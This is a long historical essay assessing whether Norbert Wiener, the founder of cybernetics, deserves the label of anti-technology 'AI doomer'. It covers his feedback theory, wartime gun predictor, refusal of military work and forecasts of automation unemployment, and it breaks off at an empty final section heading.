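# Norbert Wiener and the claim that he was an anti-technology doom-monger

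## What Wiener built, and how he came to be called a doomer

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 and founded cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Afterwards he refused military work, warned that automatic factories could cause mass unemployment, and argued that machines that could learn might act against their makers' wishes. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have rediscovered these warnings, and some present him as the first "AI doomer", a recent and often dismissive label for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

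The label combines the charge of fearing or rejecting technology itself with the charge of being pessimistic about what people will do with it. Someone can like machines very much and still be pessimistic about how people will use them, so a quotation that proves pessimism may not be evidence of hostility to technology.

### The portrayals

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over new technology, calls Wiener the original AI doomer. Its article, from about 2023, places him before the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warn about AI today. It credits him with laying foundations for the current AI boom, then lists his "dystopian predictions", including an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty", and concludes that his prophecies "didn't come true". The website Freethink reprinted the piece as *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original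 alarmist*, with a note describing Pessimists Archive as a project about "hysteria, technophobia, and moral panic". That note is the closest any of the popular portrayals comes to calling Wiener a technophobe, though it describes the newsletter's theme rather than him.

Vice put "robo-apocalypse" in the headline of its piece on an essay that Wiener wrote in 1949 and that went unpublished for six decades. The article itself is milder. It calls him a legendary mathematician and reports his view that the outcome would depend on how stupidly people behaved, though the excerpt it prints also includes a remark about machines defying our wishes.

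In August 2026 Keumars Afifi-Sabet chose a line of Wiener's about machines and slave labor for TechRadar's *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener*. He treats it as foresight about lost jobs, but notes that earlier fears of this kind mostly did not come true. He wrongly discusses the line as part of *Cybernetics* (1948). The blog Rough Type reproduces the passage from a later book, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where the competing worker must accept the "conditions" of slave labor, not the "consequences" as in TechRadar's version. *Cybernetics* does contain a similar passage, which Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints. There Wiener introduces the comparison by saying that the new development has "unbounded possibilities for good and for evil", a balance missing from TechRadar's quotation.

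Wiener's critics usually call him an alarmist while crediting his science, but he has also been misread in the opposite way. According to the publisher's description of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), people widely took him for someone "who advocated the automation of human life". The description also mentions his hope that machines would free people from repetitive drudgery and the danger he saw of dehumanizing them. Readers may have taken him for an enthusiast or a prophet of doom partly because few of them knew his work. *Cybernought* (2005), MIT Technology Review's review of a Wiener biography, called the founder of cybernetics largely forgotten.

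### Feedback

That work centers on feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next action. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, explained it with the steering engine of a ship. Any gap between the angle set at the wheel and the actual angle of the tiller opens a steam valve. The steam pushes the tiller towards the set angle, and the valve closes as the gap shrinks. If friction holds the tiller back, the gap remains and the engine pushes harder, so the steering works about equally well under light and heavy loads.

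Feedback can also make an error worse. Suppose each correction removes a fraction k of the error. The new error is then (1 − k) times the old one, and after n corrections it is (1 − k)ⁿ times the original, so it shrinks or grows depending on k.

- With k = 0.5, an error of 10 becomes 5, then 2.5, and dies away.
- With k = 1.5, each correction overshoots, but the error still shrinks: 10, −5, 2.5.
- With k = 2.2, an error of 10 becomes −12, then 14.4, then −17.3, and grows without limit.

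Once k exceeds 2, each correction leaves a larger error than the one it was meant to fix. Engineers call this swinging back and forth "hunting", and Wiener described a rudder that overshoots further each time until the steering mechanism breaks down.

Delay lowers the safe limit. With fresh measurements, k = 1.2 works well, and the error goes from 10 to −2 to 0.4. If every correction uses a reading one step old, the same k produces errors of 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1, and the swings keep widening. A system needs corrections of the right size at the right time, and feedback alone does not guarantee them.

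### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener came to study feedback through work on anti-aircraft guns. In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, he offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research. A heavy shell took up to 20 seconds to reach its target, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when it arrived.

The obvious way to predict a plane's position is to extend a straight line. In the "memory-point" version, an instrument takes the plane's position ten seconds ago and its position now, and continues the line for another 20 seconds. The forecast is three times the present position minus twice the earlier one, so an error of 10 yards in tracking the present position moves the forecast by 30 yards. Wiener counted a shell as a hit only if it burst within 40 yards. Pilots also turn, and even a pilot who means to fly straight drifts in rough air.

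Wiener first tried to approximate a perfect anticipating circuit using Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer at MIT. The approximation predicted straight stretches well but overshot enormously when the course changed direction. Improving its accuracy on smooth paths made it less stable on rough ones. The best compromise depended on how planes typically move, which is a statistical question.

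With the engineer Julian Bigelow, Wiener turned the problem into one of minimizing an average. In simplified form, the forecast of a quantity x at h steps ahead is a weighted sum of its recent values, Σ wₖ x(n − k). The best weights are those that make the average squared difference between forecast and outcome as small as possible. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives a set of linear equations:

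Σₖ wₖ R(j − k) = R(h + j), one equation for each j.

Here R(m) is the autocorrelation, the average product of two values m steps apart. Once R has been measured from past flights, the equations give the best weights without any guess about the pilot's intentions. The same reasoning gives a filter, which recovers a message from a signal mixed with noise.

Wiener knew that squared error was an imperfect substitute for counting hits. A shell that misses by 100 yards is as useless as one that misses by a mile, but the second adds far more to the average squared error. He used squared error because he could find no workable mathematics for the real objective.

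The tests showed how much this mattered. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, a confidential report now open to the public, compared his method with the ten-second memory point on two recorded flights, numbered 303 and 304. On flight 303, which had supplied the statistics, his forecasts were the closer ones 67% of the time but scored only 43 hits to 41. On flight 304, which was new to the method, they lost by 48 to 53. In January 1943 he reported a further comparison, in which the statistical method corrected a simpler straight-line forecast and drew on data from both flights:

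| Method | Hits, flight 303 | Hits, flight 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Line from a fixed starting point | 6 | 35 |
| Line from the position ten seconds earlier | 22 | 55 |
| Fixed-point line with statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

He found statistical methods that slightly improved the score on one flight or the other, but none that improved it on both. He thought the main obstacle was that a plane has ample time to change course in 20 seconds. His method would probably do better over shorter times, but at short range the army had light, rapid-firing guns whose gunners could watch their tracer fire and correct by eye. He concluded that work on long-range predictors had reached diminishing returns and that effort should go into making them simple and quick to produce. A proper design would need data from perhaps hundreds of flights and would come too late for that war.

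This is why the device never saw combat, as Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman note in Technology and Society. Wiener had advised against his own machine because of its hit count. His moral objection to weapons work came later, in a 1947 letter. The officials who had paid for the research still thought it worthwhile and expected the theory to find other uses. Wiener later wrote that the government had adopted its principles for smoothing data.

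### From gunnery to cybernetics

In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian of science Peter Galison says that the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, but that the administrators who saw it found even that uncanny. It seemed to anticipate what a person meant to do. Galison traces cybernetics to this experience. Wiener had no access to the enemy pilot's mind, so he treated pilot and plane together as one self-correcting machine, and then analyzed the Allied gunner in the same way.

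Wiener and Bigelow reasoned that if people control their movements by feedback, they should also suffer from its characteristic fault, which is to overshoot and swing uncontrollably. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness does this to a patient who reaches for a pencil. Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor, which is often associated with injury to the cerebellum. Patients with the opposite fault, who have lost the sense of where their limbs are and have nothing to replace it, cannot pick up the pencil at all. Wiener took the tremor as significant confirmation that at least some voluntary movement is controlled by a loop that runs from the nerves to the muscles and back through the senses.

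The three men published the idea in 1943, defining purposeful behavior as behavior that an observer can interpret as directed to a goal. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this ruled out nothing. By this definition, he argued, a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve would have a purpose, and so would a roulette wheel with a weight in its rim. Wiener and a colleague accepted that the weighted wheel had a purpose but called it passive, unlike a guided missile, which actively corrects its course. Their reply leaves open whether self-correction is all that people mean by intention.

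Wiener and his colleagues settled on the name "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947, taking it from the Greek for steersman. *A brief etymology of cybernetics* (Tangherlini, 2008) notes that Plato had used the Greek word in connection with governing, and that the physicist André-Marie Ampère apparently had a French version for the art of government. Wiener's book *Cybernetics* followed in 1948, and MIT Libraries' *Year 88* (2011) traces "cyborg" and "cyberspace" back to it. Pessimists Archive is wrong to treat cybernetics as simply Wiener's word for AI, because the field covered nerves, electrical filters and steering engines as well as computers. Wiener had also worked on computer design. In 1940 he sent Bush a memorandum recommending electronic, binary machines that would store data and run without human intervention. He did not claim sole credit for these ideas, which he said were in the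 spirit of the time.

### What others had already founded

Admirers sometimes credit Wiener with feedback itself, and he did not invent it. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, begins with float valves in the water clocks of the ancient Greeks. In the late 1780s Matthew Boulton and James Watt fitted steam engines with a governor, a spinning device that regulates speed. The mathematics came before Wiener as well:

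- James Clerk Maxwell worked out in 1868 when a governor of a certain type would be stable.
- Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, realized in 1927 that negative feedback could reduce distortion in telephone amplifiers.
- Harry Nyquist, Black's colleague, published a general test for the stability of such circuits in 1932.
- Harold Hazen of MIT summarized the theory of servomechanisms, machines that correct their own position, in 1934.

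Wiener openly acknowledged earlier work on feedback. He chose the name "cybernetics" partly to honor Maxwell's paper, since "governor" comes from the same Greek root. Conway and Siegelman report that he learned about feedback as an engineering concept from Bigelow in 1941. But they overstate his priority when they write that no rigorous science of communication existed before him, since Nyquist and the German engineer Karl Küpfmüller had already analyzed how fast a telegraph line can carry signals. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov also reached an essentially similar method of statistical prediction somewhat earlier than Wiener. Wiener acknowledged this, adding that he had learned of Kolmogorov's work only when his own was well under way.

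Wiener's contribution was still large. He made prediction and filtering into a statistical science that engineers could use, and he extended the idea of feedback from engineering to the study of living things and society.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more serious version of the doom charge than the popular articles do. He credits Wiener with explaining purpose in physical terms, and admires his view that laws, customs and a free press act as feedback by which a society corrects itself. But he finds a "dystopian dread of runaway technology" in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and thinks it conflicts with this view because a society with good feedback can tame its machines. As evidence, he points out that governments and engineers learned from accident statistics, and that rates of accidental death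 in industry, transport and the home fell by more than 95% from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century.

The evidence is good for dangers of that kind, where accidents are frequent and there is time after each one to make corrections before the next. It is weaker for harms that arrive faster than institutions can respond. In Wiener's theory, late or excessive corrections can make an error larger, and Pinker acknowledges that badly adjusted feedback can send a society into "unpredictable lurches and oscillations". Wiener could therefore believe in social feedback and still doubt that it would work in time.

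Some people hoped that cybernetics would improve our understanding of society enough to outweigh what it added to the concentration of power. Wiener called this "a very slight hope" in a passage he wrote in 1947 for *Cybernetics*, which Steve Heims quotes in his introduction to the 1989 reprint of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The line is strong evidence of Wiener's pessimism, which here concerns power in human hands.

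## The 1947 refusal to work for the military

Wiener wrote of his "very slight hope" in November 1947. He had already become known outside mathematics that January, when the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). In it, he turned down a request from an unnamed research scientist at a large aircraft corporation. The scientist was working on guided missiles and wanted a copy of a paper Wiener had written during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, a government body. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* wrongly attributes the request to the Air Force.

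Wiener conceded that the paper belonged to the government and that his correspondent was free to ask the government for it, but he refused to supply it himself. Scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously wants it, but he thought that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki they had to consider the consequences first. In his view, the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He argued that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect American civilians.

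The last claim was too sweeping, since a guided missile can also shoot down an attacking bomber, which was the purpose of Wiener's own anti-aircraft predictor. All these reasons concern weapons and the people who control them. He did not mention computers, automatic factories or learning machines. He also opposed secrecy, warning that if wartime limits on discussion among scientists continued in peacetime, they would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science. He admitted that he was now censoring his own ideas, but said he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate".

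Wiener also admitted that anyone who tried hard enough could get the paper, so his refusal was mostly a way to raise the moral question in public. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a two-part column for the socialist paper *Labor Action*, praised him as honest and courageous. In the second part, Fenwick called the refusal honorable but of limited use, and thought some of Wiener's critics were less moral than he was but reasoned better.

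Wiener (1956) told the story differently in *I Am a Mathematician*, the second volume of his autobiography. He wrote that the request was for his "newer work", and he connected his refusal with a worry, dating from 1944, that automatic factories would cause unemployment. He also placed the episode before Hiroshima, which cannot be right, because the letter discusses the bombing. The letter is better evidence of his reasons than a memoir written years later.

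The memoir is more useful for what he thought of the bomb. He was glad the war had ended without an invasion of Japan, but disturbed that a few thousand people could now threaten millions with destruction at little immediate risk to themselves. He suspected that officials had wanted to use the bomb partly to justify the billions they had spent on it. He called the technical work "splendid" but saw no sign of similar quality in the policy-making, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he was an enemy of technology.

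### How far the refusal went

Wiener ended his letter by saying that he did not expect to publish future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". Read strictly, this would have ruled out publishing much of his mathematics, but in practice his refusal was narrower.

A former colleague had proposed Wiener to lead or advise a computing project in California. The Bureau of Standards was to run it, but Wiener expected the armed services to take up all its capacity for years. He declined, objecting to the military purpose, the secrecy and the police examination of his opinions, though he added that he would probably have refused anyway because he did not see himself as an administrator. He then felt that he could not consistently speak at a Harvard conference on computing machines that the university and the Navy were sponsoring. About two weeks beforehand, he asked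 the organizer, Howard Aiken, to release him. Aiken crossed out Wiener's name on the printed programs, and when reporters asked, Wiener confirmed that the *Atlantic* letter was connected with his withdrawal.

Yet he had given a lecture on prediction theory at Princeton, knowing that the material could eventually have military uses. He relied on the abstractness of the talk and the "natural inertia" of his colleagues to prevent any immediate application. He also allowed publishers to reprint his wartime report on prediction, nicknamed the "yellow peril", at about the time they published *Cybernetics*. Missile designers could then read the theory behind the predictor. He does not say whether this report was the paper that the aircraft scientist had wanted.

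Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Call for Ethical Engagement* therefore goes too far in saying that he refused any project with potential applications to weapons. He refused to help particular weapons projects and to join military ones, but he kept publishing general theory that the military could use. Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener* says that he urged other scientists to join him, but his letter was more modest. He wrote that he was circulating it so that they could make "their own independent decisions".

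The refusal still put Wiener at a disadvantage. He took no grants from the Defense Department, and Technology and Society, drawing on the historian Ronald Kline, describes him as sitting on the sidelines while cybernetics became established in two laboratories with military funding. One was MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, though he still worked there on a device for deaf people with Jerome Wiesner, the engineer MIT chose to lead its cybernetics research.

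Another overstatement is the physicist Freeman Dyson's claim, in a review of a Wiener biography for The New York Review of Books, that Wiener decided after Hiroshima to have nothing to do with either government or industry. Wiener did turn down engineering consultancies, but he said this was because companies wanted his name more than his ideas and because their questioning exhausted him. He lectured to managers, wrote to the union leader Walter Reuther about automation, and traveled to India as a guest of its government.

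### Why he did not suppress cybernetics

Wiener recalls in his memoir "toying with the notion" of suppressing his ideas about cybernetics because of their dangers. He concluded that other people would soon publish them, probably with less attention to the social dangers. "I could not get off the back of this bronco", he wrote, and he decided to go ahead with the work.

In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener set out the reasoning more fully:

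1. Cybernetics has great possibilities for good and for evil, and its founders can only hand it over to the existing world, "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima".
2. They cannot prevent its development, because the ideas "belong to the age".
3. If they try to suppress it, they will only leave the subject to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers".
4. The best they can do is to help a large public understand where the work is leading, and to keep their own efforts to fields remote from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology.

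Kolmogorov had independently reached much the same method of prediction, which supports the claim that the ideas belonged to the age. But someone may be able to delay even an inevitable discovery, and that might give institutions time to prepare. Wiener did not discuss that possibility.

His advice also seems to conflict with his argument. If scrupulous researchers all move into physiology, they leave the weapons to the irresponsible engineers, just as they would by keeping silent. He could reply that silence also leaves the public ignorant, whereas a scientist who publishes and then refuses military work at least gives other people a chance to control the results. That reply relies almost entirely on public understanding.

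Wiener did not expect cybernetics to do much to cure society's problems, though some of his friends hoped it would. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to give much of his energy to the attempt, but he declined for a technical reason. His statistical methods need long runs of data gathered under roughly constant conditions, and societies change too quickly to supply them. He wrote that it would be little use to combine figures on the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process, which transformed steelmaking. He also believed that power always collects in the hands of the most unscrupulous people, but he gave no argument for this.

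These doubts lay behind his "very slight hope". Yet in the same pages he describes a machine that he wanted somebody to build.

### The hearing glove and the Boston Arm

That machine was an artificial leg with a sense of touch. A person who loses a leg loses sensation as well as support and muscle power, and the limb-makers of 1947 replaced only the support and some of the power. The wearer of a jointed leg could not feel where the knee and ankle were and walked unsurely on rough ground. To restore the lost feedback, Wiener proposed putting strain or pressure gauges in the joints and sole and passing their readings to vibrators on healthy skin. He had told "the proper authorities" about the idea, without much success.

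He made more progress with hearing. *Sensory Replacement*, a later progress report from MIT's electronics laboratory, dates the first report on tactile stimulation by Wiesner, Wiener and their colleagues to January 15, 1949. Their apparatus, called Felix, used filters to divide speech into five frequency bands. The energy in each band controlled the strength of a vibrator on one finger, so each spoken word produced its own pattern across the hand. Levine (1950) wrote a master's thesis on the subject under Wiesner, *The transmission of speech by senses other than the ear*.

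After brief practice with 12 words, a user could identify 91% of them correctly, compared with about 8% by guessing. The result was encouraging, but telling a dozen known words apart is much easier than following a conversation. The team then tried stimulating the forearm electrically through seven channels, and eventually dropped the project because of other work.

*On Disability and Cybernetics* (Mills, 2011) describes how Wiener met the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller in February 1950. He told her that the glove was his first "constructive application of cybernetics to human beings", and she later tried it at MIT. Wiener's biographer Steve Heims saw the device as an attempt "to turn swords into ploughshares". Mills finds this sentimental and places the glove in a longer history of telephone engineering and the teaching of speech to deaf people. The two accounts are compatible, since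 an engineer can use existing methods and still have moral reasons for choosing the problem. Wiener's choice fits the advice he had given in *Cybernetics*.

His idea for artificial limbs took longer. According to Alter's *Bioelectric Control of Prostheses* (1966), Wiener pointed out in the early 1950s that the signals that once moved a lost limb are still present in the amputee's body, and suggested using them to control an artificial one. British and Soviet groups took this up before any American group. The surgeon Melvin Glimcher saw the Soviet device and approached Wiener, who recommended the MIT engineer Amar Bose as a supervisor. Alter, Bose's doctoral student, began work in February 1962 with money from the Liberty Mutual Insurance Company.

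Harvard Medicine (2018) adds that Wiener had been Glimcher's patient, in hospital with a broken hip, and that their conversations led to a collaboration. Robert Mann, an MIT engineer who had worked on rockets, joined them. Mann (2002) likewise traces his research on limbs indirectly to Wiener's accident.

Alter's system picked up the electrical activity of the biceps and triceps through the skin of the upper arm. It converted each signal to a single polarity, smoothed it, and used the result to drive a motorized elbow. Most earlier devices lacked graded control, but his subject could vary the elbow's movement at will. Alter thought the most important remaining problem was letting wearers sense the arm's position without looking at it. Wiener had identified the same problem in artificial legs almost 20 years earlier.

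Wiener died in 1964 and did not see the finished prototype. Liberty Mutual presented the Boston Arm at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1968, and some newspapers said it moved "just by thinking", according to Boston magazine's *The Boston Arm*. The article also reports that a company in Holliston, Massachusetts, still makes a descendant of the arm. The Army, Navy and Air Force also helped pay for Alter's research through a joint electronics program. Wiener's refusal of military work evidently did not stop him from helping to start a project that later received military money.

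### Advice to India

In December 1953 Wiener began a seven-week lecture tour of India, and afterwards he recommended that the country consider automatic factories, even though he worried about their effect on American workers. He thought India had scientists as good as any and an unlimited supply of unskilled labor, but few skilled technicians. If it industrialized in the usual way, with masses of poorly paid factory workers, it risked repeating the misery of nineteenth-century Manchester. An automatic factory would need only a few engineers and highly skilled maintenance workers. He believed India could train these within a few decades, whereas building a large class of factory workers with a decent standard of living would take much of a century.

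The obvious difficulty is how everyone else would make a living. Wiener answered that unemployment causes misery but a lack of goods causes more, and that automatic factories could supply those goods. He did not explain how people without wages would buy them. He conceded that rapid automation might create worse evils than it cured ("I do not know"), and asked only that India examine the option before rejecting it.

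Dyson says that this advice is "bearing fruit" in India's software industry, but the connection is loose. According to Dyson, Wiener did encourage technical institutes, but his main proposal concerned factories that make goods with few workers, and Dyson gives no evidence that it shaped Indian policy. The advice is still valuable as evidence of Wiener's attitude, because it shows that he was willing to recommend automation to a poor country as a possible way to avoid suffering.

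### The biographers' verdicts

Heims published a joint biography of Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann in 1980. After the war, von Neumann accepted government money for his research and Wiener refused it. According to Dyson, Heims portrayed this difference as a struggle between an evil genius who served war and a good one who served peace. Pesi Masani, a mathematician who had worked with Wiener, focused on the mathematics in his 1990 biography of Wiener, but he also reprinted a long, friendly letter about the brain that von Neumann sent Wiener in November 1946. Dyson takes the letter as proof that Heims exaggerated. Wiener also recommended Julian Bigelow, his partner on the anti-aircraft predictor, to build von Neumann's computer at Princeton, which is hard to reconcile with a general hostility to computers.

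Conway and Siegelman's 2005 biography, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, is mainly about Wiener's unhappiness and strange behavior, according to Dyson, though its title sounds like a judgment on his warnings. It describes long depressions and a damaging break in 1951 with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, after Wiener's wife told him that McCulloch's young colleagues had seduced the Wieners' daughter. Dyson says that the story was false and that the break ended Wiener's hopes of uniting cybernetics with biology. He also cautions that the evidence for the wife's part in it comes from one man, speaking ten years later. Wiener still did some work in biology, where he continued to study brain waves and helped to start the work on artificial arms.

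Dyson comes closest to supporting the doomer label. He writes that Hiroshima confirmed Wiener's growing belief that the technology he had helped to create was "fundamentally dangerous". But in Dyson's account, Wiener feared the disasters that would follow if computers and automatic machinery stayed in the hands of secretive military and industrial organizations. Dyson adds that Wiener wrote with "equal eloquence" about the good that automatic machinery could do if people used it intelligently to make poor societies rich. The fears outweigh the hopes in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, but "equal" is a fair description of what Wiener wrote about India.

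## The warnings about automatic factories, 1949 to 1954

Wiener had been warning Americans about automatic factories for years when he recommended them to India. He thought that under American business practices the same machines could put so many people out of work that the Depression would look mild. He made his most specific forecasts in these warnings, and the one about mass unemployment was wrong. In them he also offered to help a trade union suppress the machines, which is better evidence of hostility to technology than anything his popular critics quote.

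### How the machines would replace workers

In Wiener's account, the first industrial revolution replaced muscle power, and a second would replace routine judgement. *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949) uses arithmetic as an example. A person who multiplies on paper follows rigid, memorized rules. An abacus, a desk calculator and an electronic computer follow the same rules, though the computer may finish in seconds what once took hours. Much factory and office work also consists of following rules, so a machine could do that too.

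He described the automatic factory most fully in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In the 1954 edition, it works like this:

1. Sensors such as thermometers, photoelectric cells and thickness gauges report the state of the work as numbers.
2. A computer combines these readings with its instructions, which engineers of the time supplied on tape, and chooses the next operation.
3. Effectors, such as motors, valves and clutches, carry out the operation.
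4. The sensors measure the result, and the computer uses it to correct what it does next. This is feedback.

On a car assembly line, for example, a photoelectric device could follow spots of paint to bring a drill close to the right place on the frame. Smooth metal lugs on the frame would then position the drill exactly. Writing the instructions took great skill, but a factory would need to do it only once for each setup. Wiener estimated that a computer adequate for factory control would cost a few thousand dollars if manufacturers made it in moderate numbers.

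If a controller cost $5,000, lasted five years and did the work of one person, it would cost $1,000 a year, leaving aside power and repairs. An American factory worker in 1950 earned about $3,000 a year. An employer who could buy the machine would have no financial reason to pay a person more than $1,000 a year for the same work, so the machine would set a ceiling on wages. This is what Wiener meant when he compared competing with the machine to competing with slave labor.

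Wiener expected clerks to face the same competition as factory hands. He thought corner groceries and garages would escape it, because they were too small to afford the machines or their work was too varied. Farm laborers would have some protection for similar reasons.

The argument shows how a particular job can lose its market value, but it does not show that the people who held it will find no other work. Cheaper goods leave buyers with money to spend on other things, and the businesses that supply those things need workers. Wiener admitted that the timing of the change was largely an economic matter, "on which I am not an expert", but he was much less cautious about how many people would lose their jobs.

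### "The Machine Age" and the missing "if"

In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of the New York Times, invited Wiener to describe "the ultimate machine age." The essay did not appear until 2013, when the reporter John Markoff published excerpts. According to Markoff, Markel was dissatisfied with the first draft and asked for another. An editor then thought the new version had lost some of the best material and asked for the old one back, but Wiener was traveling in Mexico and gave up on the essay. The scholar Anders Fernstedt found the later draft in MIT's archives in December 2012.

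The newsletter Pessimists Archive reports that Wiener predicted machines would bring an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" by making possible "the factory substantially without employees". This joins phrases from different parts of his essay. Wiener mentions the factory without employees when he describes the engineering. Later, he predicts the cruelty if people combine the machines with "the valuation of human beings on which our present factory system is based". The newsletter omits this condition about how employers value workers, and so attributes the cruelty to the machines alone.

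The full sentence is still pessimistic, because its condition describes the factory system that already existed. Wiener was predicting cruelty unless something changed. In the sentence before it, he wrote without any "if" that the machines had a great capacity to reduce the routine worker's economic value until he was "not worth hiring at any price". He added that even an age of abundance would not make up for the pains of transition unless people were both humane and intelligent.

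The newsletter does quote the essay's last line, where Wiener writes that people can be humble and live well with the help of machines, or be arrogant and die. Readers can tell from this that he thought people had a choice, but they can't tell that the cruelty depended on that choice.

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener had already called for "a society based on human values other than buying or selling". Getting there would take planning and struggle, which he hoped could stay "on the plane of ideas". Adamson, in *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, calls these words profoundly radical, though he notes that Wiener avoided political labels. In them Wiener set out values but did not explain how people without jobs would get an income.

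### The letter to Walter Reuther

In the summer of 1949 a large corporation asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control equipment. He refused to advise it, and on August 13 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. Noble (1995) reprints the whole exchange in *Progress without People*.

Wiener outlined the machine he would have recommended and wrote that it would "undoubtedly" lead to factories without employees. He guessed that a critical situation was "bound to arise under any condition" in ten to twenty years. If a war took workers into the armed forces and industry rushed to replace them, he thought large-scale unemployment might come within two years.

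Wiener suggested that Reuther's union might help produce the machines itself and secure the profits for an organization that served labor. He also acknowledged that Reuther might favor "the complete suppression" of the ideas. "In either case," he wrote, "I am willing to back you loyally."

Wiener offered to support suppression, although a year earlier, in the passage of *Cybernetics* that Radical Notes reprints, he had ruled it out. But he warned Reuther that other people would have the same ideas even if he stayed passive, so he had good reason to think the policy he was offering to support would fail.

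The offer supports the anti-technology label, because suppressing the machines would also have meant losing whatever good they could do. But the rest of the letter counts against it. Wiener expected disaster from the machines "in the hands of the present industrial set-up", and the only course he argued for was union ownership. If Reuther showed no interest, he planned to look for a company with a liberal and honest labor policy and give it his ideas. He is unlikely to have planned this if he objected to the machines themselves.

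The historian Noble defended the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, and urged modern workers to resist new technology. Wiener's letter only partly supports this position, since Wiener would also have been content for workers to own the machines and keep the profits.

Reuther telegraphed four days later that he was "deeply interested" and wanted to meet after his negotiations with Ford. The Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists correspondence between them up to 1952. Reuther later gave Congress a similar warning. According to Time's *Automation*, he described an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117, and he called on the government to plan for automation before it caused mass unemployment.

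Wiener told an official of the typographers' union that machines would take over the trade within a generation. Adamson reports that the official more or less ignored him, and that the forecast was right.

### The two editions of *The Human Use of Human Beings*

Wiener took the argument to the general public in August 1950, with the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Heims quotes him as saying that he meant the book as a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". Wiener had in mind organizations, with or without computers, in which all orders come from above and no information goes back up.

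The Brooklyn Daily Eagle covered the book on August 18, in an article that the blog Afflictor reproduces. It opens with the reporter's summary that if Russia does not ruin America, "the robots will". The article quotes Wiener as giving the new tools "10 or 20 years to come into their own", and a nearly identical sentence appears in the 1954 edition. There he was estimating how long industry would take to adopt the machines, whereas in the letter to Reuther he had used the same period for the arrival of a crisis.

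The newspaper's warning about unemployment was milder than the book's. It reported that if the nation misused the machines, the result would make the Depression look like a "pleasant joke". In the 1954 edition, Wiener called it "perfectly clear" that competition with automatic machines would produce unemployment on that scale. He had just explained that industrialists would install whatever brought a quick profit and let the public "pick up the pieces", so he was assuming that business would carry on as usual, but he was still extremely confident in his prediction.

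Wiener also expressed hope about automatic factories in both editions. In the 1954 version, he wrote that repetitive factory work is so "deadly uninteresting" that its disappearance may be good in the long run and may give people the leisure they need for their full cultural development. He added that they might waste this leisure, as he thought they had largely wasted radio and the movies.

The 1954 edition is less gloomy. The corresponding passage no longer contains the phrase "a decade or more of ruin and despair", which the Eagle had quoted four years earlier. Wiener instead wrote that he had attended two big meetings with business managers and was delighted that many of them understood the social dangers. He concluded, "I do not feel as thoroughly pessimistic as I did" when the first edition came out. He was admitting that he had been thoroughly pessimistic in 1950, and the passage is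 also evidence that he changed his mind when he met people who might act on the warning. Heims points out that the revision also removed much of Wiener's criticism of American capitalism, and suspects that the anti-Communist climate of 1954 made a publisher prefer a less political book. The softer tone may therefore not be entirely Wiener's.

Time's *Come the Revolution*, from about 1951, describes a dinner of this kind, held by the Society for the Advancement of Management. The magazine reported that people had "pooh-poohed" Wiener as an alarmist, but that nobody laughed this time. A Remington Rand executive described a computer that could work out a complicated payroll for 10,000 employees in 40 minutes, though he expected businesses to adopt such machines gradually. Luther Gulick, head of the Institute of Public Administration, was more worried. He estimated that machines could replace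 78.4% of the men in factories with more than 100 employees, and would replace about 7.5 million workers within ten years. Wiener was not the only person making such forecasts, and Gulick's was more precise than his.

Wiener's most hopeful statement from these years comes from his paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery", which the computer scientist Arthur Samuel, formerly of IBM, dated to 1952. In comments on the paper, also titled *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called it level-headed and quoted Wiener's view that the machine age could be "one of the greatest flourishing of human prosperity and culture". Here too Wiener attached a condition, "if we accept the primacy of man over his means of production". Anyone who quotes the prediction without the condition makes the same mistake as Pessimists Archive, in the opposite direction.

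In the same paper, Wiener said the danger came from machines that embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from any will of their own. Samuel contrasts this calm view with what he calls Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with automation in later years. But Wiener had made his worst unemployment forecasts before 1952, so his views did not simply grow more pessimistic with age.

### What happened to jobs

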